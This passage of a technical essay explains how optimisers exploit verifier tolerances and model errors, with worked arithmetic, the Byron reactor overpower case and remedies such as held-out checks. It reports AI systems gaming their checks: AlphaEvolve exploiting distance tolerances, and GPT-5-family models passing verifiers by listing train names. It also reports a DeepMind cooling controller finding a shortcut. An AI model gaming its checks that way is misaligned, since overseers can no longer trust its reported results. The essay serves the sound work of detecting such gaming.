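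A reviewer can test for this by simulating the loss of the largest running unit and checking whether the plant stays within its limits. This test doesn't catch failures that disable both units at once, such as the loss of a shared power supply or cooling-water pump. Adding the expected cost of failure to the objective is more flexible, but it depends on failure rates that the plant's operators may hardly know. If the idle chiller failed to start one time in 40 instead of one in 20, the expected loss would be €25,000 and the strategy would save money overall.

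Some margins are not worth keeping. Evonik's butene models save steam by running the plant closer to the purity specification, which is a real improvement if the product still meets the specification when the feed changes. Before approving a smaller margin, the reviewer needs to know which events the margin protects against and how much time the plant would have to respond.

### Whether enough constraints would solve the problem

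Each of these failures has a remedy, so a long enough list of constraints may seem sufficient to prevent them all. In the building, a single temperature limit rules out the 70 °C outcome. A plant also has far fewer things to protect than the wider world, and permits, equipment ratings and experienced operators already identify many of them. One of DeepMind's controllers worked under such a list in a live trial.

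A constraint that fixes a variable removes one free direction, and fixing all n − m of them would leave nothing to optimise. Limits, such as a maximum temperature, keep the directions free but restrict how far the optimiser can go. They work only if the model predicts the limited quantity well. In the wastewater study, 15 unsafe strategies passed even though N₂O had a limit.

The list can also miss something. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People rate three of the four switch settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. If an objective copies the first three ratings but gives the crash a 1, a strong optimiser will choose the crash. The paper proves that, unless some outcome already has the highest possible rating, an error about just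 one outcome can be enough to cause this. It also identifies conditions under which this can happen even when the objective responds to everything people value.

These results show that disastrous objectives exist, but they don't show that engineers are likely to write them. Nobody would deliberately score a crash as the best outcome. A more realistic danger is that a model gives a dangerous setting a high score because it has no data on that setting. Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how hard a system optimises, for instance by having it pick at random among the better options instead of always taking the top one.

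Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. The first is to hold everything the objective omits at its present value. In their model, this guarantees that a higher score is a real improvement, but someone has to know what was omitted and be able to hold it steady. It would also block many unfamiliar strategies. The second is to let people revise the objective as they see the results. They prove that this can guarantee improvement if people choose the scored quantities well, the optimiser gives things up only when doing so raises its score, and it makes changes slowly relative to how often people intervene.

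Regular review works for problems that show up quickly. Checking total electricity use monthly would reveal the server-fan problem, but not a catalyst that will fail a year early or a backup that will not start. Detecting those requires an inspection, a test or a cost estimate before adopting the strategy. Constraints are still the best general remedy, but writing them requires knowing what the plant is for.

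### Evidence from operating plants

The evidence above comes mostly from simulations. The N₂O measurements come from a real reactor, but the experimenters changed the airflow as a test, not because an optimiser proposed it. The server-fan, catalyst, storage and backup-chiller cases are hypothetical calculations.

Simethy and colleagues came closer to live operation by replaying records from two Danish wastewater plants. Their software made each decision before they compared it with what had happened, but it did not control either plant. At Avedøre, near Copenhagen, a rule that relied on the model whenever conditions resembled past operation had an unsafe acceptance rate of 27%. Adding their consistency check cut this to 5%. At the other plant the rate fell from 8% to zero, but the stricter rule also rejected some safe operation. The replay shows that a model can wrongly approve unsafe operation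 at a real plant, but not that an optimiser would steer towards those errors.

A case in a live plant would be hard to recognise from outside, because the score would improve and the balances would close. Outsiders would probably learn of it only if the operator measured something the objective omitted and published the unflattering result. Nothing published suggests that Yokogawa's agents at the Fadhili gas plant exploit their objective, but the reported savings don't rule it out. To check, an outsider would need the missing figure for gas purity. They would also need to know whether other units now use more energy, whether the amine degrades faster over a year, and whether the unit can still cope when the incoming gas contains more hydrogen sulphide than usual.

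## How search uses up a checker's tolerance

Balance-consistent exploitation leaves no residual for a check to find. Other unsound strategies do leave one, but it is small enough to pass. Suppose a plant receives 100 tonnes of feed an hour, and a reviewer accepts any strategy whose mass balance closes to within 2%. A proposal can then include 2 tonnes an hour of product that doesn't exist. At $800 a tonne and 8,000 operating hours a year, this fictitious product is worth:

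2 × 800 × 8,000 = $12.8 million a year

The reviewer cannot demand a perfect balance, because meter readings vary and computers round their results. The global test has a critical value to allow for the variation in readings. *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a guide from the optimisation software company Gurobi, warns that a test with no room for rounding may reject the truly optimal solution.

Reviewers usually base the tolerance on errors that are unrelated to how good a strategy looks. Suppose the mass balances of sound strategies have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hour. A tolerance of ±2 tonnes per hour then passes about 95% of these strategies. Positive and negative errors are equally common, so they roughly cancel over many strategies.

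Errors stop cancelling out when an optimiser picks the strategy predicted to make the most product, because this favours positive errors. About 0.6% of candidates have errors between +1.9 and +2.0 tonnes per hour, so a search through 1,000 will include about six, and all six pass the check.

The same thing can happen with real meters. Many liquid hydrocarbons expand by about 0.1% per °C, so a meter that measures volume will read about 2% higher if the product leaves 20 °C warmer. If nobody corrects the reading for temperature, an optimiser scored on it will favour warmer product, and the plant will seem to make 2 extra tonnes an hour.

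### The largest of many errors

Suppose N candidates are equally good, and their predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The chance that one error exceeds a large value t falls roughly as e^(−t²/2σ²), so the expected number of errors above t is about N times that. The largest error should be near the value of t where the expected number is one:

N × e^(−t²/2σ²) = 1, which gives t = σ√(2 ln N)

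This overshoots because it leaves out a factor that changes slowly with t. For 100,000 candidates it gives 4.8σ, while the true average is 4.4σ.

| Candidates | σ√(2 ln N) | Average largest error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.1σ | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 3.0σ | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.7σ | 3.2σ |
| 10,000 | 4.3σ | 3.9σ |
| 100,000 | 4.8σ | 4.4σ |

The error already exceeds half of 4.4σ after 100 candidates, so modestly reducing the search offers little protection. A 2σ band limits the damage by rejecting the 4.4σ error, but the best-scoring survivor is likely to move closer to the edge of the band as the number of candidates grows.

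Smith and Winkler (2006) describe the general problem in *The optimizer's curse*. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is honest and unbiased.

Real candidates are not equally good, and the expected disappointment shrinks as their true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction to their paper, after recalculating some of their simulation results. When one strategy is far better than the rest, it is usually chosen because it is better rather than because its value was overestimated.

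Their remedy is to discount high estimates with Bayesian methods. If true gains vary between strategies with standard deviation τ, and estimates have errors with standard deviation σ, the expected true gain is:

average gain + (estimate − average gain) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Suppose τ is 0.5 and σ is 1 tonne per hour. The best of 100,000 estimates will be about 4.9 tonnes per hour above average, but only a fifth of that, about 1 tonne per hour, is likely to be real. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post with the same title as Smith and Winkler's paper, mentions a similar Bayesian analysis published a year after theirs. Choosing τ is difficult because a plant may have little evidence about how much unfamiliar strategies really differ.

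The figure of 4.4σ also depends on the errors being independent. If all the errors share a common part, so that each pair has a correlation of 0.75, the average largest error halves to 2.2σ. The common part shifts every estimate by the same amount, so it does not affect the ranking, and comparing candidates will not reveal it. In process models, neighbouring settings tend to have similar errors, so 100,000 candidates might behave like 1,000 independent ones. The average largest error would then still be 3.2σ. An optimiser that climbs towards higher scores may find larger errors than random sampling would.

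Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, make selection much worse. If the chance of a large error falls exponentially with its size (a Laplace distribution), the largest of 100,000 errors averages about 8σ. If the chance is inversely proportional to the cube of the size, as in a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the largest is typically about 30σ. Simulators that sometimes stop before they converge can produce such errors, since most of their results are accurate but a few are wildly wrong. A tolerance removes the wildly wrong results only if their errors cause an imbalance in the check.

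### Trickle flow

Some planning problems involve yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a pipeline. Engineers represent the decision with a switch y, which should be 0 for closed or 1 for open, and link it to the flow x:

x ≤ 1,000,000 × y

The flow must be 0 when the switch y is 0, and can be up to a million units when y is 1, a limit meant to be more than the route would ever need. Gurobi's solver accepts any value of y within 0.00001 of a whole number, so a route with y at 0.00001 counts as closed but can carry 10 units. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls this a trickle flow.

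The trickle can also be nearly free. If opening the route costs $500,000, the model charges $500,000 × y, which is $5.

Gurobi says its solver does not explicitly search for solutions that are feasible only because of a tolerance, but it can still reach them. Solvers of this kind generally begin by letting y take any value between 0 and 1. Minimising cost then pushes y down to the smallest value the flow allows, which is x divided by a million. For a flow of 10 units or less, that value already counts as zero, so the solver accepts it without searching further.

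The best repair is often to use what the engineer knows about the plant. If the route could never carry more than 1,000 units, replacing the million with 1,000 cuts the trickle from 10 units to 0.01 without changing the tolerance. When no smaller bound is available, the engineer can state the rule directly as "if y is 0, then x is 0", which may be more accurate but often takes longer to solve. According to Gurobi, tightening the tolerance often takes significantly more computation and has limited success. Gurobi instead recommends a setting that makes the solver look for solutions that still work when every switch is rounded to exactly 0 or 1, though this slows the solver modestly and doesn't always succeed.

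Even a tolerance of 0.00001 can matter when it is multiplied by a million. Before accepting any tolerance, a reviewer should therefore work out how much an optimiser could gain by using all of it. For the 2% mass balance, one line of arithmetic gives $12.8 million.

### AlphaEvolve and nearly equal distances

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and revises programs, and a scoring program called a verifier selects which ones to keep. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the verifiers instead of solving the problems.

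A problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős asks whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. To show that the answer is no, AlphaEvolve had to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at equal distances. Computers store most distances only approximately, so the first verifier accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve exploited this tolerance by putting many of the corners in almost the same place.

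Suppose 12 points lie on a circle in three tight clusters of four. From any point, the distances to the four points in another cluster differ by at most the cluster's width. If the verifier accepts differences up to 10⁻⁸, clusters 10⁻⁹ wide will pass. The polygon is convex and has 12 distinct corners, but it doesn't help answer Erdős's question.

Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score in three steps:

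1. They scaled each polygon so that its two most distant corners were 1 apart.
2. For each corner, they found the four most similar distances to other corners and measured how far these were from their average, as a ratio.
3. They divided this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side.

The ratio is 1 when the distances are equal, and it can't go any lower. Moving two corners ten times closer together therefore makes the score about 100 times worse. After the repair, AlphaEvolve found no polygons in which every corner had four others at equal distances, so the apparent solution had depended entirely on the tolerance. It did find polygons with three, which mathematicians already knew to be possible.

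Another problem is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two of them touch when their centre lines are exactly 2 apart. A verifier that counted touching pairs would need a tolerance for "touching". Georgiev and colleagues instead summed the squared errors in these distances and had AlphaEvolve minimise the total. They also required the cylinders to touch inside a cube 100 units wide, because AlphaEvolve could otherwise have exploited numerical errors by using nearly parallel cylinders.

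For seven cylinders, the total fell to about 10⁻²³, which agrees with an earlier proof that seven can touch. For eight, AlphaEvolve couldn't get it below 0.003. Eight cylinders form 28 pairs, so if the errors were equal, each distance would be wrong by about 0.01, or 0.5%. A verifier with a 1% tolerance would have accepted this as a solution to a problem that is still open. The remaining error is much better evidence than a pass, because researchers can check whether more searching brings it closer to zero.

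The search is still useful despite exploits of this kind. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of the 67 problems and matched it in 36.

### Exact and worst-case checks

If the only error is rounding, a more precise calculation can nearly eliminate the tolerance. *An Improved Lower Bound for Packing 203 Equal Spheres* (2026) describes a separate program that rechecked a packing of spheres in a cube using 100-digit arithmetic. The program tested all 20,503 pairs of spheres and all 1,218 sphere-wall pairs for overlap, and found no violations. The paper notes that this is not a proof by interval arithmetic, which calculates lower and upper limits that are certain to contain the true value. A sphere passes an interval check only if it fits at the unfavourable end of the range.

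Exact arithmetic can require a narrower search. In a problem about points and lines, Georgiev and colleagues needed to know whether a point lay exactly on a line. They restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts, which a computer can handle exactly. But some arrangements of points and lines can't meet these restrictions, so the search excludes some valid answers.

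A worst-case check is another option. In the three-dimensional version of a puzzle about moving a sofa around corners, AlphaEvolve proposed a path and the verifier calculated the largest sofa that could follow it. Checking the sofa only at separate moments might let it cut through a wall in between, so the verifier counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, while Georgiev and colleagues' best estimate is 1.84. The strict check lowered the volume by less than 2%, and the result still beat the earlier designs, the larger of which they estimate at 1.77. A 5% reduction would have put the result below 1.77 and hidden a real improvement.

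Search does not always use up the tolerance. Several AI systems have tried to pack 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve, whose verifier allowed no overlap, reached 2.63586. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system whose main search, with a tolerance of one millionth, reached 2.63598, about 0.00012 higher.

Increasing every radius by half a millionth would use the whole overlap tolerance and add 0.000013 to the total, about a ninth of the gain. The tolerance is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. ShinkaEvolve's developers also found that shrinking each radius by 10⁻⁸ removed every violation, so the packing used no more than about 2% of the permitted overlap. A second search with AlphaEvolve's exact verifier gave almost the same total.

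Comparing such records requires knowing the tolerance used for each, which can be hard to establish. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives ShinkaEvolve's tolerance as 10⁻⁷, but ShinkaEvolve's own paper gives it as 10⁻⁶. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) avoids most of the problem by adjusting the radii after the search and leaving a safety margin of 10⁻¹⁵ for rounding.

A reviewer at a chemical plant can require a simulator's predicted flows to have a residual of less than a kilogram per hour, but measured flows need a wider tolerance because meters are less accurate. The plant should therefore set separate tolerances for the two, although reviewers may be tempted to use the wider one for both.

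### Tighter bands and penalties

For meter readings, the obvious remedy is a narrower band. In the 100-tonne plant, where honest errors have a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hour, this is what it costs:

| Band on the residual | Sound strategies that fail | Most fictitious product that can pass | Value per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±2 t/h | 5% | 2 t/h | $12.8 million |
| ±1 t/h | 32% | 1 t/h | $6.4 million |
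| ±0.5 t/h | 62% | 0.5 t/h | $3.2 million |
| ±0.4 t/h on a 24-hour average | 5% | 0.4 t/h | $2.6 million |

Narrowing the band to half a tonne rejects most good strategies. Averaging over a day is better because random errors partly cancel, so the band can shrink without more false rejections. The last row assumes the errors in successive hours are independent. If a meter reads high all day, averaging does not reduce that error.

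A penalty makes the optimiser pay for its residual instead of passing or failing it. If each tonne of fictitious product earns $800, a charge of more than $800 per tonne of residual removes the incentive. A charge on the square of the residual is common but works differently. If the residual is r tonnes per hour and the charge is c × r² dollars per hour, the optimiser gains

800r − cr²

which is greatest when r = 400/c. This never reaches zero, however large c is. Holding r to 0.1 tonnes per hour requires a c of 4,000, and a sound strategy with an honest error of 1 tonne per hour would then lose $4,000 an hour. The optimiser would learn to avoid good strategies in parts of the plant with poor meters. Neither penalty affects fictitious gains that leave no residual, such as product moved on paper from one outlet stream to another.

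### Small errors with the same sign

A balance check on a plant, like the energy audit of the simulated swimmers, has to cover the whole run, because a false gain too small to fail the check in any one hour adds up over a month. The residual is positive when the plant reports more product than its feed can supply. Over n hours, independent random hourly errors with standard deviation σ typically total about σ√n, while a constant false gain of b per hour totals bn.

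Suppose the false gain is 0.5 tonnes per hour, well inside the 2-tonne band. After 100 hours it totals 50 tonnes, while random errors typically total 10. Even a false gain of 0.1 tonnes per hour, worth $640,000 a year, totals 800 tonnes after 8,000 hours, while random errors typically total about 89.

Engineers can monitor this continuously with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each hour they update a running figure S with the latest residual r:

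S_new = max(0, S + r − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary scatter from building up, and an alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. With k at 0.25 and h at 12 tonnes, standard approximations give a false alarm about once every eight months of continuous running. A false gain of 0.5 tonnes per hour triggers the alarm after about two days on average, and one of 2 tonnes per hour does so within a working shift. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays real ones.

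An optimiser can get around a running total in tonnes by alternating positive and negative errors when the price changes. Reporting 2 tonnes too much in an hour when product sells for $900 a tonne, and 2 tonnes too little in an hour when it sells for $700, leaves the tonnage balanced but adds a fictitious $400 every two hours. If the price were constant, the false gains and losses would cancel. A second running total in dollars, with each residual multiplied by that hour's price, fixes the problem.

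An alarm does not identify the cause. If the feed meter reads 0.5% low, the sum will rise exactly as it does for a false gain of 0.5 tonnes per hour, and that drift may be unrelated to the optimiser. A CUSUM also doesn't work if the monitored instrument supplies the figure it is compared with, which was a problem at the Byron nuclear plant. Someone has to recalibrate the meters or measure the product another way.

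### Fresh measurements

Measuring the chosen strategy again is the most direct way to correct for the optimiser's curse. The strategy was chosen partly because of the error in its first estimate. The error in a new measurement had no influence on the choice, so on average the new measurement gives the true value. If the winning strategy's first estimate is 4.9 tonnes per hour above average and a repeat trial gives 1.2, the second figure is the better estimate.

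This works only if engineers don't use the new results to select again. If they retest the ten best strategies and adopt whichever does best, they will tend to pick one whose new measurement error is high. When the strategies are equally good, the winner's new figure will be too high by about 1.5σ on average. A third measurement of that one strategy would remove the bias but take more time on the plant.

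Repeating a trial with the same meter repeats any systematic error. In the warm product example, the volume meter would read 2% high again. Weighing the tankers that leave the site would reveal the error within days, because the meter would be counting 2 tonnes an hour, or 48 tonnes a day, of product that doesn't exist.

### A check kept out of the search

A measurement like the tanker weights is most valuable if it is never part of the optimiser's score. Otherwise the search will start to select for errors in the weighing too.

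Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested this kind of second check on language models. The models received descriptions of trains and had to write a rule explaining which ones travel east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The usual verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right answer for each train shown. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, which explains nothing. The second check renames the trains and cars and applies the same rule again, so a list of the old names fails while a real rule still works.

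Models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, including the GPT-5 family, sometimes submitted lists, while the other models tested never did. GPT-5-mini submitted more lists when it used more computation, with none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The experiment tested models from 2025 on a single type of puzzle, so these counts are weak evidence about current systems.

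In a further experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one scored by the usual verifier and the other by the check with new names. The gap between the first copy's scores on the two checks grew during training, while the second copy's gap stayed near zero. This is a good argument for training on the best check available. But the gap was measured with the same two checks, so it could not have revealed a new trick that passed both. An engineer who gives the optimiser a better check therefore still needs a different one in reserve.

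A reserved check also wears out with use. Suppose an unsound strategy has a 5% chance of passing it. If engineers send each failed proposal back to the optimiser and test the next one, the chance that at least one of 20 unsound proposals passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

assuming that the results are independent. The optimiser doesn't need to see the check for this to happen, because discarding the failures is itself a form of selection. Keeping the overall chance near 5% would mean reducing each proposal's chance of a wrong pass to about 0.25%, and a test that strict will turn away more sound strategies. A plant should at least record how many proposals failed before one passed. A pass on the first attempt deserves more trust than a pass on the twentieth.

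## Measurement uncertainty in practice: reactor overpower at Byron

From about May 2000 to August 2003, two reactors at the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois ran above their licensed power while the control room showed 100%. Operators held the calculated power at its limit, but the calculation used a flow reading that was too low.

The Byron case shows that when a plant runs right at a limit, a meter that reads low makes it exceed that limit by about the size of the error. An optimiser rewarded for output would also run at the limit. If it could choose when to recalibrate the meter, it might favour moments when the reading was lowest, because search tends to favour errors that raise the score. The case involved no AI, though. Engineers chose the meter and defended its readings, and nobody searched thousands of strategies for the best score, so it can't show how often an optimiser would find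 such an error.

### The reactor heat balance

Byron's reactors heat pressurised water, which boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, in steam generators. The plant calculates the reactor's power from an energy balance:

reactor power = feedwater flow × (enthalpy of steam − enthalpy of feedwater) − heat from coolant pumps

Enthalpy here is the energy that each kilogram carries. The full calculation also includes small terms, such as one for water drained from the steam generators.

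*Byron Station, Unit 1, Licensed Thermal Power Limit Verification* (2003), by the plant's operator, Exelon, gives the design values. About 2,020 kg of feedwater enters each second at 229 °C and leaves as steam at 71 bar, gaining roughly 1,785 kJ per kilogram. That comes to about 3,600 MW, slightly more than the licensed 3,586.6 MW because the coolant pumps add some heat.

The flow measurement matters most. A 1% error in flow changes the calculated power by 36 MW, while a 1 °C error in feedwater temperature changes it by about 9 MW. Neutron detectors also indicate reactor power, but operators regularly adjust them to match the heat balance, so the detectors would share its error.

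### Two uses for a better flow meter

US rules allow for errors in this calculation. Appendix K of the federal reactor regulations requires plants to analyse a loss of coolant as if the reactor had been running at 1.02 times its licensed power or more. The extra 2% covers instrument error, and operators may not use it to make electricity.

A plant with a more accurate meter can ask for part of the allowance back, which engineers call measurement uncertainty recapture. In an example from NRC (2007), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a plant that shows its power measurement is accurate to 0.5% can apply to raise its licensed power by the other 1.5%. At Byron's size, that would be 54 MW of heat.

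A better meter can also recover output lost to a fouled one. Plants usually measure feedwater flow with a venturi, a narrow throat in the pipe where the pressure drops as the water speeds up. Deposits in the throat increase the drop, so the venturi reads too high and operators reduce power to keep the calculated value at 100%. Nuclear Engineering International reports losses of 0.5–3.0%. Correcting the reading restores the output without changing the licence or the 2% allowance.

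Byron was using its new meter to recover output, according to Exelon and the NRC's *Overpower Issues with Ultrasonic Flow Measurement (UFM)* (2004). The plant's 5% increase in licensed power in 2001 was a separate change. Of the 30 US reactors that used the same type of meter, 17 used it to recover output and 13 to support a higher licensed power. The NRC had reviewed the calculations for the 13 but had not specifically reviewed the installations at the 17.

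### How a low reading raised the power

The meter, called Crossflow, sends ultrasound across the pipe at two places a known distance apart. Eddies in the water alter the signal, and a computer measures how long the upstream pattern takes to reappear downstream. Dividing the distance by this time gives the speed of the eddies. A factor from laboratory tests converts this to the average speed of the water, which the computer uses to calculate the flow.

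Byron did not run Crossflow continuously. Engineers used it from time to time to calculate a correction factor:

correction factor = Crossflow reading / venturi reading

The plant's computer then multiplied every venturi reading by this factor, which was about 0.976 on Unit 1. If the uncorrected readings were right, a calculated power of 100% meant a true power of 100/0.976, or about 102.5%.

The heat balance could not reveal the error in the flow reading. It had one equation and one unknown, the reactor's power, so there was no residual to test. A flow reading 2.4% too low produced a power figure 2.4% too low.

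But the two meters disagreed by more than their stated accuracy allowed. Exelon put the uncertainty at 1.07% for the venturis and 0.69% for Crossflow, both at 95% confidence. If these errors were independent, the global test for a 2.4% difference gives a statistic of about 14, against a critical value of 3.84. At least one meter was therefore outside its stated accuracy, though the test can't identify which.

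Exelon had found no change in the correction factor that it could attribute to fouling, which makes venturis read high and would have explained the gap. The factor stayed within 0.002 of 0.976 after the 2001 power increase, even when engineers recalculated it twice in connection with a reactor trip, which can shake deposits loose. A constant error in either the venturis or Crossflow was still possible.

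The expected benefit of the correction was also small. By Exelon's figures, it reduced the uncertainty of the calculated power from 1.72% to 1.56%.

### Evidence from the rest of the plant

Byron and Exelon's nearby Braidwood plant have two similar reactors each, and all four had produced about the same amount of electricity before Crossflow. Afterwards, Byron 1 produced 12.9 MW more than Braidwood 1, and 16.0 MW more once both had raised their licensed power. Byron 1 had the larger flow correction. If the corrections were raising real power, Byron 1 should have produced about 17 MW more than Braidwood 1 before the licensed power increase and 20 MW more after it, close to what the tests found.

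Exelon also found that key steam flows and pressures at Byron 1 were about 1% higher than at Braidwood 1, and took this as consistent with Byron 1's higher electrical output. It was consistent, but running the reactor above its power limit would also raise the steam flows and pressures along with the electrical output.

The fuel was also running down early. Operators dissolve boron in the reactor coolant to absorb neutrons, and remove it as the fuel burns. When none is left, the reactor can no longer sustain full power. Before Crossflow, Byron 1 reached this point when the design calculations still predicted 15 parts per million of boron. In the first complete fuel cycle afterwards, it reached this point when they still predicted 50. Exelon equates 10 parts per million with about three days at full power, so the extra 35 are about 10 days, or 2% of an 18-month cycle. Running 2.5% above the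 limit would shorten the cycle by about that much.

Exelon replied that 50 was within the range of 10 to 60 seen recently at its other Byron and Braidwood units. But the 60 came from Byron 2 after it started using Crossflow. In the last cycles before the meters were used, all four units were between 10 and 20. Other changes, including the 2001 power increase, may have contributed to the rise.

A mass balance would have been another warning. For May 2002, Exelon listed a corrected feedwater flow equivalent to 2,033 kg per second, while the meters on the pumps that supply this water totaled 2,115. The two flows are almost identical in the plant's design. The gap was 4%, but would have been 1.5% without the correction. The pump meters may not be accurate enough to settle the matter, but they supported the uncorrected venturi readings.

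According to Exelon's *Byron Station Thermal Power Measurement* (2003), Byron stopped using the correction factors after a review in February 2002 found the fuel anomaly. The company's fuel specialists then decided that the fuel use was within the predicted range, and Byron started using the factors again. The next month, a review with the meter's vendor found that the meters were working as designed.

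According to the NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*, one of the agency's technical branches concluded on 13 January 2003 that the Byron and Braidwood reactors were running above their limits. The NRC asked Exelon for assurance about Byron 1, and Exelon answered on 5 February that the reactor was within its licensed power.

### August 2003

Exelon then started a new series of tests. Feedwater reaches the steam generators through one large pipe, the header, which divides into four lines. The Crossflow meters were on those lines, so engineers added another on the header, where the flow should equal the sum of the flows in the four lines.

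The totals agreed at Braidwood 1 in May, but at Byron 1 in August they differed by 1.572%, more than the permitted 0.70%. Engineers also found abnormal signals from some of the meters.

The vendor informed Byron of the discrepancies by letter on 28 August. According to the plant's first estimates, given in NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 2, 2003* (2003), Unit 1 had exceeded its licensed power by about 1.5% (54 MW of heat) and Unit 2 by about 0.6% (21 MW). The Unit 2 estimate came from similar abnormalities in one of its four meters. Byron reduced power on both units and went back to the uncorrected venturi readings. Three days later Braidwood 2 reported a possible excess of up to 0.8%.

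Going back to the venturis turned out to be better than cutting power by the estimated excess of 1.5%, which would have left the reactor above its limit. The change removed the entire correction, so Unit 1's electrical output fell by 32 MW, or about 2.6%.

### A second meter with some of the same error

The first estimates assumed that the header meter was right. To test this, engineers added a radioactive tracer to the feedwater and calculated the flow from how much the water diluted it. Exelon's *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow* (2004) reports that the header meter was also reading low and that the venturis were accurate. Exelon therefore recalculated the excess power from the largest correction applied to each unit.

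| Reactor | Average correction factor after power increase | Excess if the venturis were right | First estimate, August 2003 | Worst case, March 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byron 1 | 0.976 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.62% |
| Byron 2 | 0.982 | 1.9% | 0.6% | 1.88% |
| Braidwood 1 | 0.992 | 0.9% | None | 1.07% |
| Braidwood 2 | 0.989 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.21% |

Comparing two meters shows only the difference between their errors. If the line meters on Byron 1 read about 2.5% low and the header meter about 1% low, the test would show a gap of 1.5%, close to the 1.572% that engineers found. Braidwood 1 is more worrying because its meters passed the test in May even though the reactor was above its limit. The two sets of readings presumably shared nearly the same error, so comparing them could not reveal it.

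The tracer was better evidence because it works on a different principle, though it has errors of its own. Lyon's draft NRC evaluation, *CROSSFLOW* (2006), describes one set of chemical tracer tests with a sensitivity of about 0.5%. An error of that size would matter for a claim of 0.5% accuracy but is too small to explain an excess of 2.6%.

Exelon first blamed noise from pressure pulses in the pipes, which it said had interfered with the ultrasound. A diagnostic tool that could have identified the problem had not been used. But the header meters had shown no noise, so after the tracer test Exelon called the noise explanation incomplete. It also listed a lack of questioning attitude among the contributing causes.

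Unit 1's worst case exceeded the 2% allowance. Exelon and Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, therefore reviewed possible accidents at 102.62% power plus 2% for measurement error, and every result met the safety criteria. The NRC later rated the overpower events as having low safety significance because accident analyses contain other margins.

### The regulator's later view

The NRC had approved Crossflow in March 2000 on the basis that it could measure flow to within 0.5%. Caldon, which sold a competing meter, had written to the agency the month before and later presented its concerns to staff, according to an NRC meeting record. Caldon had a commercial reason to object, but its doubts about Crossflow's accuracy proved justified.

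Lyon's draft identifies a weak assumption in the original approval. The laboratory factor applies only where water has passed through enough straight pipe for its flow pattern to settle, and the NRC came to doubt that plants have straight runs that long. Byron's meters were about 30 pipe diameters beyond the nearest bend, twice the required distance. In some plants, water still swirled at locations that met the vendor's guidance, which made the factor wrong.

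The vendor's own tests could miss this. Its installers looked for a place where moving the meter changed the reading by no more than the claimed uncertainty, so they had to assume the accuracy they were trying to confirm. Once a meter was running, the laboratory factor could drift by about as much as the claimed uncertainty before an alarm sounded.

Both reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland also ran above their limits, from July 2003 to September 2005. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Fort Calhoun in Nebraska gave up an approved but unused power increase because of possible errors in the same type of meter.

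In September 2007 the NRC suspended its approval of Crossflow for new and future use. Its reasons included the reliance on laboratory calibration, the treatment of noise and the lack of regular in-plant calibration against a traceable standard. The NRC continued to accept Caldon's meters, which measure the water's speed along several paths across the pipe.

### A higher limit in 2014

In 2014 the NRC allowed Byron and Braidwood to use meters from Cameron, which had taken over Caldon, to recapture part of the 2% allowance. Holden (2014) returned the agency's draft evaluation with Exelon's comments in *Braidwood/Byron MUR Package for Proprietary and Factual Error Review*. The draft gives an uncertainty of less than 0.3% for flow and of 0.37% for reactor power. Subtracting 0.37% from the 2% allowance leaves 1.63%, or about 58 MW per reactor. A laboratory had tested each of Byron 1's four meters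 in a model of that meter's pipework and in three other arrangements.

The new Cameron meters' readings were also disputed. Between May and September 2011, operators held Byron 1's power steady by these meters while the venturis and several other instruments indicated a rise of roughly 0.25%. The plant had begun adding polyacrylic acid to the feedwater to control deposits in the steam generators. When the plant stopped adding it, the venturi readings fell relative to the Cameron meters within a day, and when the plant resumed, they rose by about 0.15%. This is good evidence that the chemical affected the venturis, but it does not explain why turbine pressure and pump flow had also risen, and the investigators did not agree on a cause.

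NRC staff nevertheless accepted the new meters. The disagreement was about a tenth of the one at Byron 1 in 2003, and it was smaller than the instruments' combined uncertainty. A real error of 0.25% could also fall within that uncertainty, so it mattered too that the disagreement had stopped growing, which staff confirmed with operating data from October 2011 to May 2013.

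## Two strategies from DeepMind's cooling controllers, put through the checks

At Byron, engineers had two flow meters that disagreed and relied on the one that let the reactors produce more. In 2021 an AI controller did something similar with two thermometers in a building's cooling system. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built the controller to save energy, and the controller also found a simpler way to do that, which was to make the cooling towers work harder. These systems are old for AI, but they ran real plants, and DeepMind published enough detail to check both strategies.

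### From advice to control

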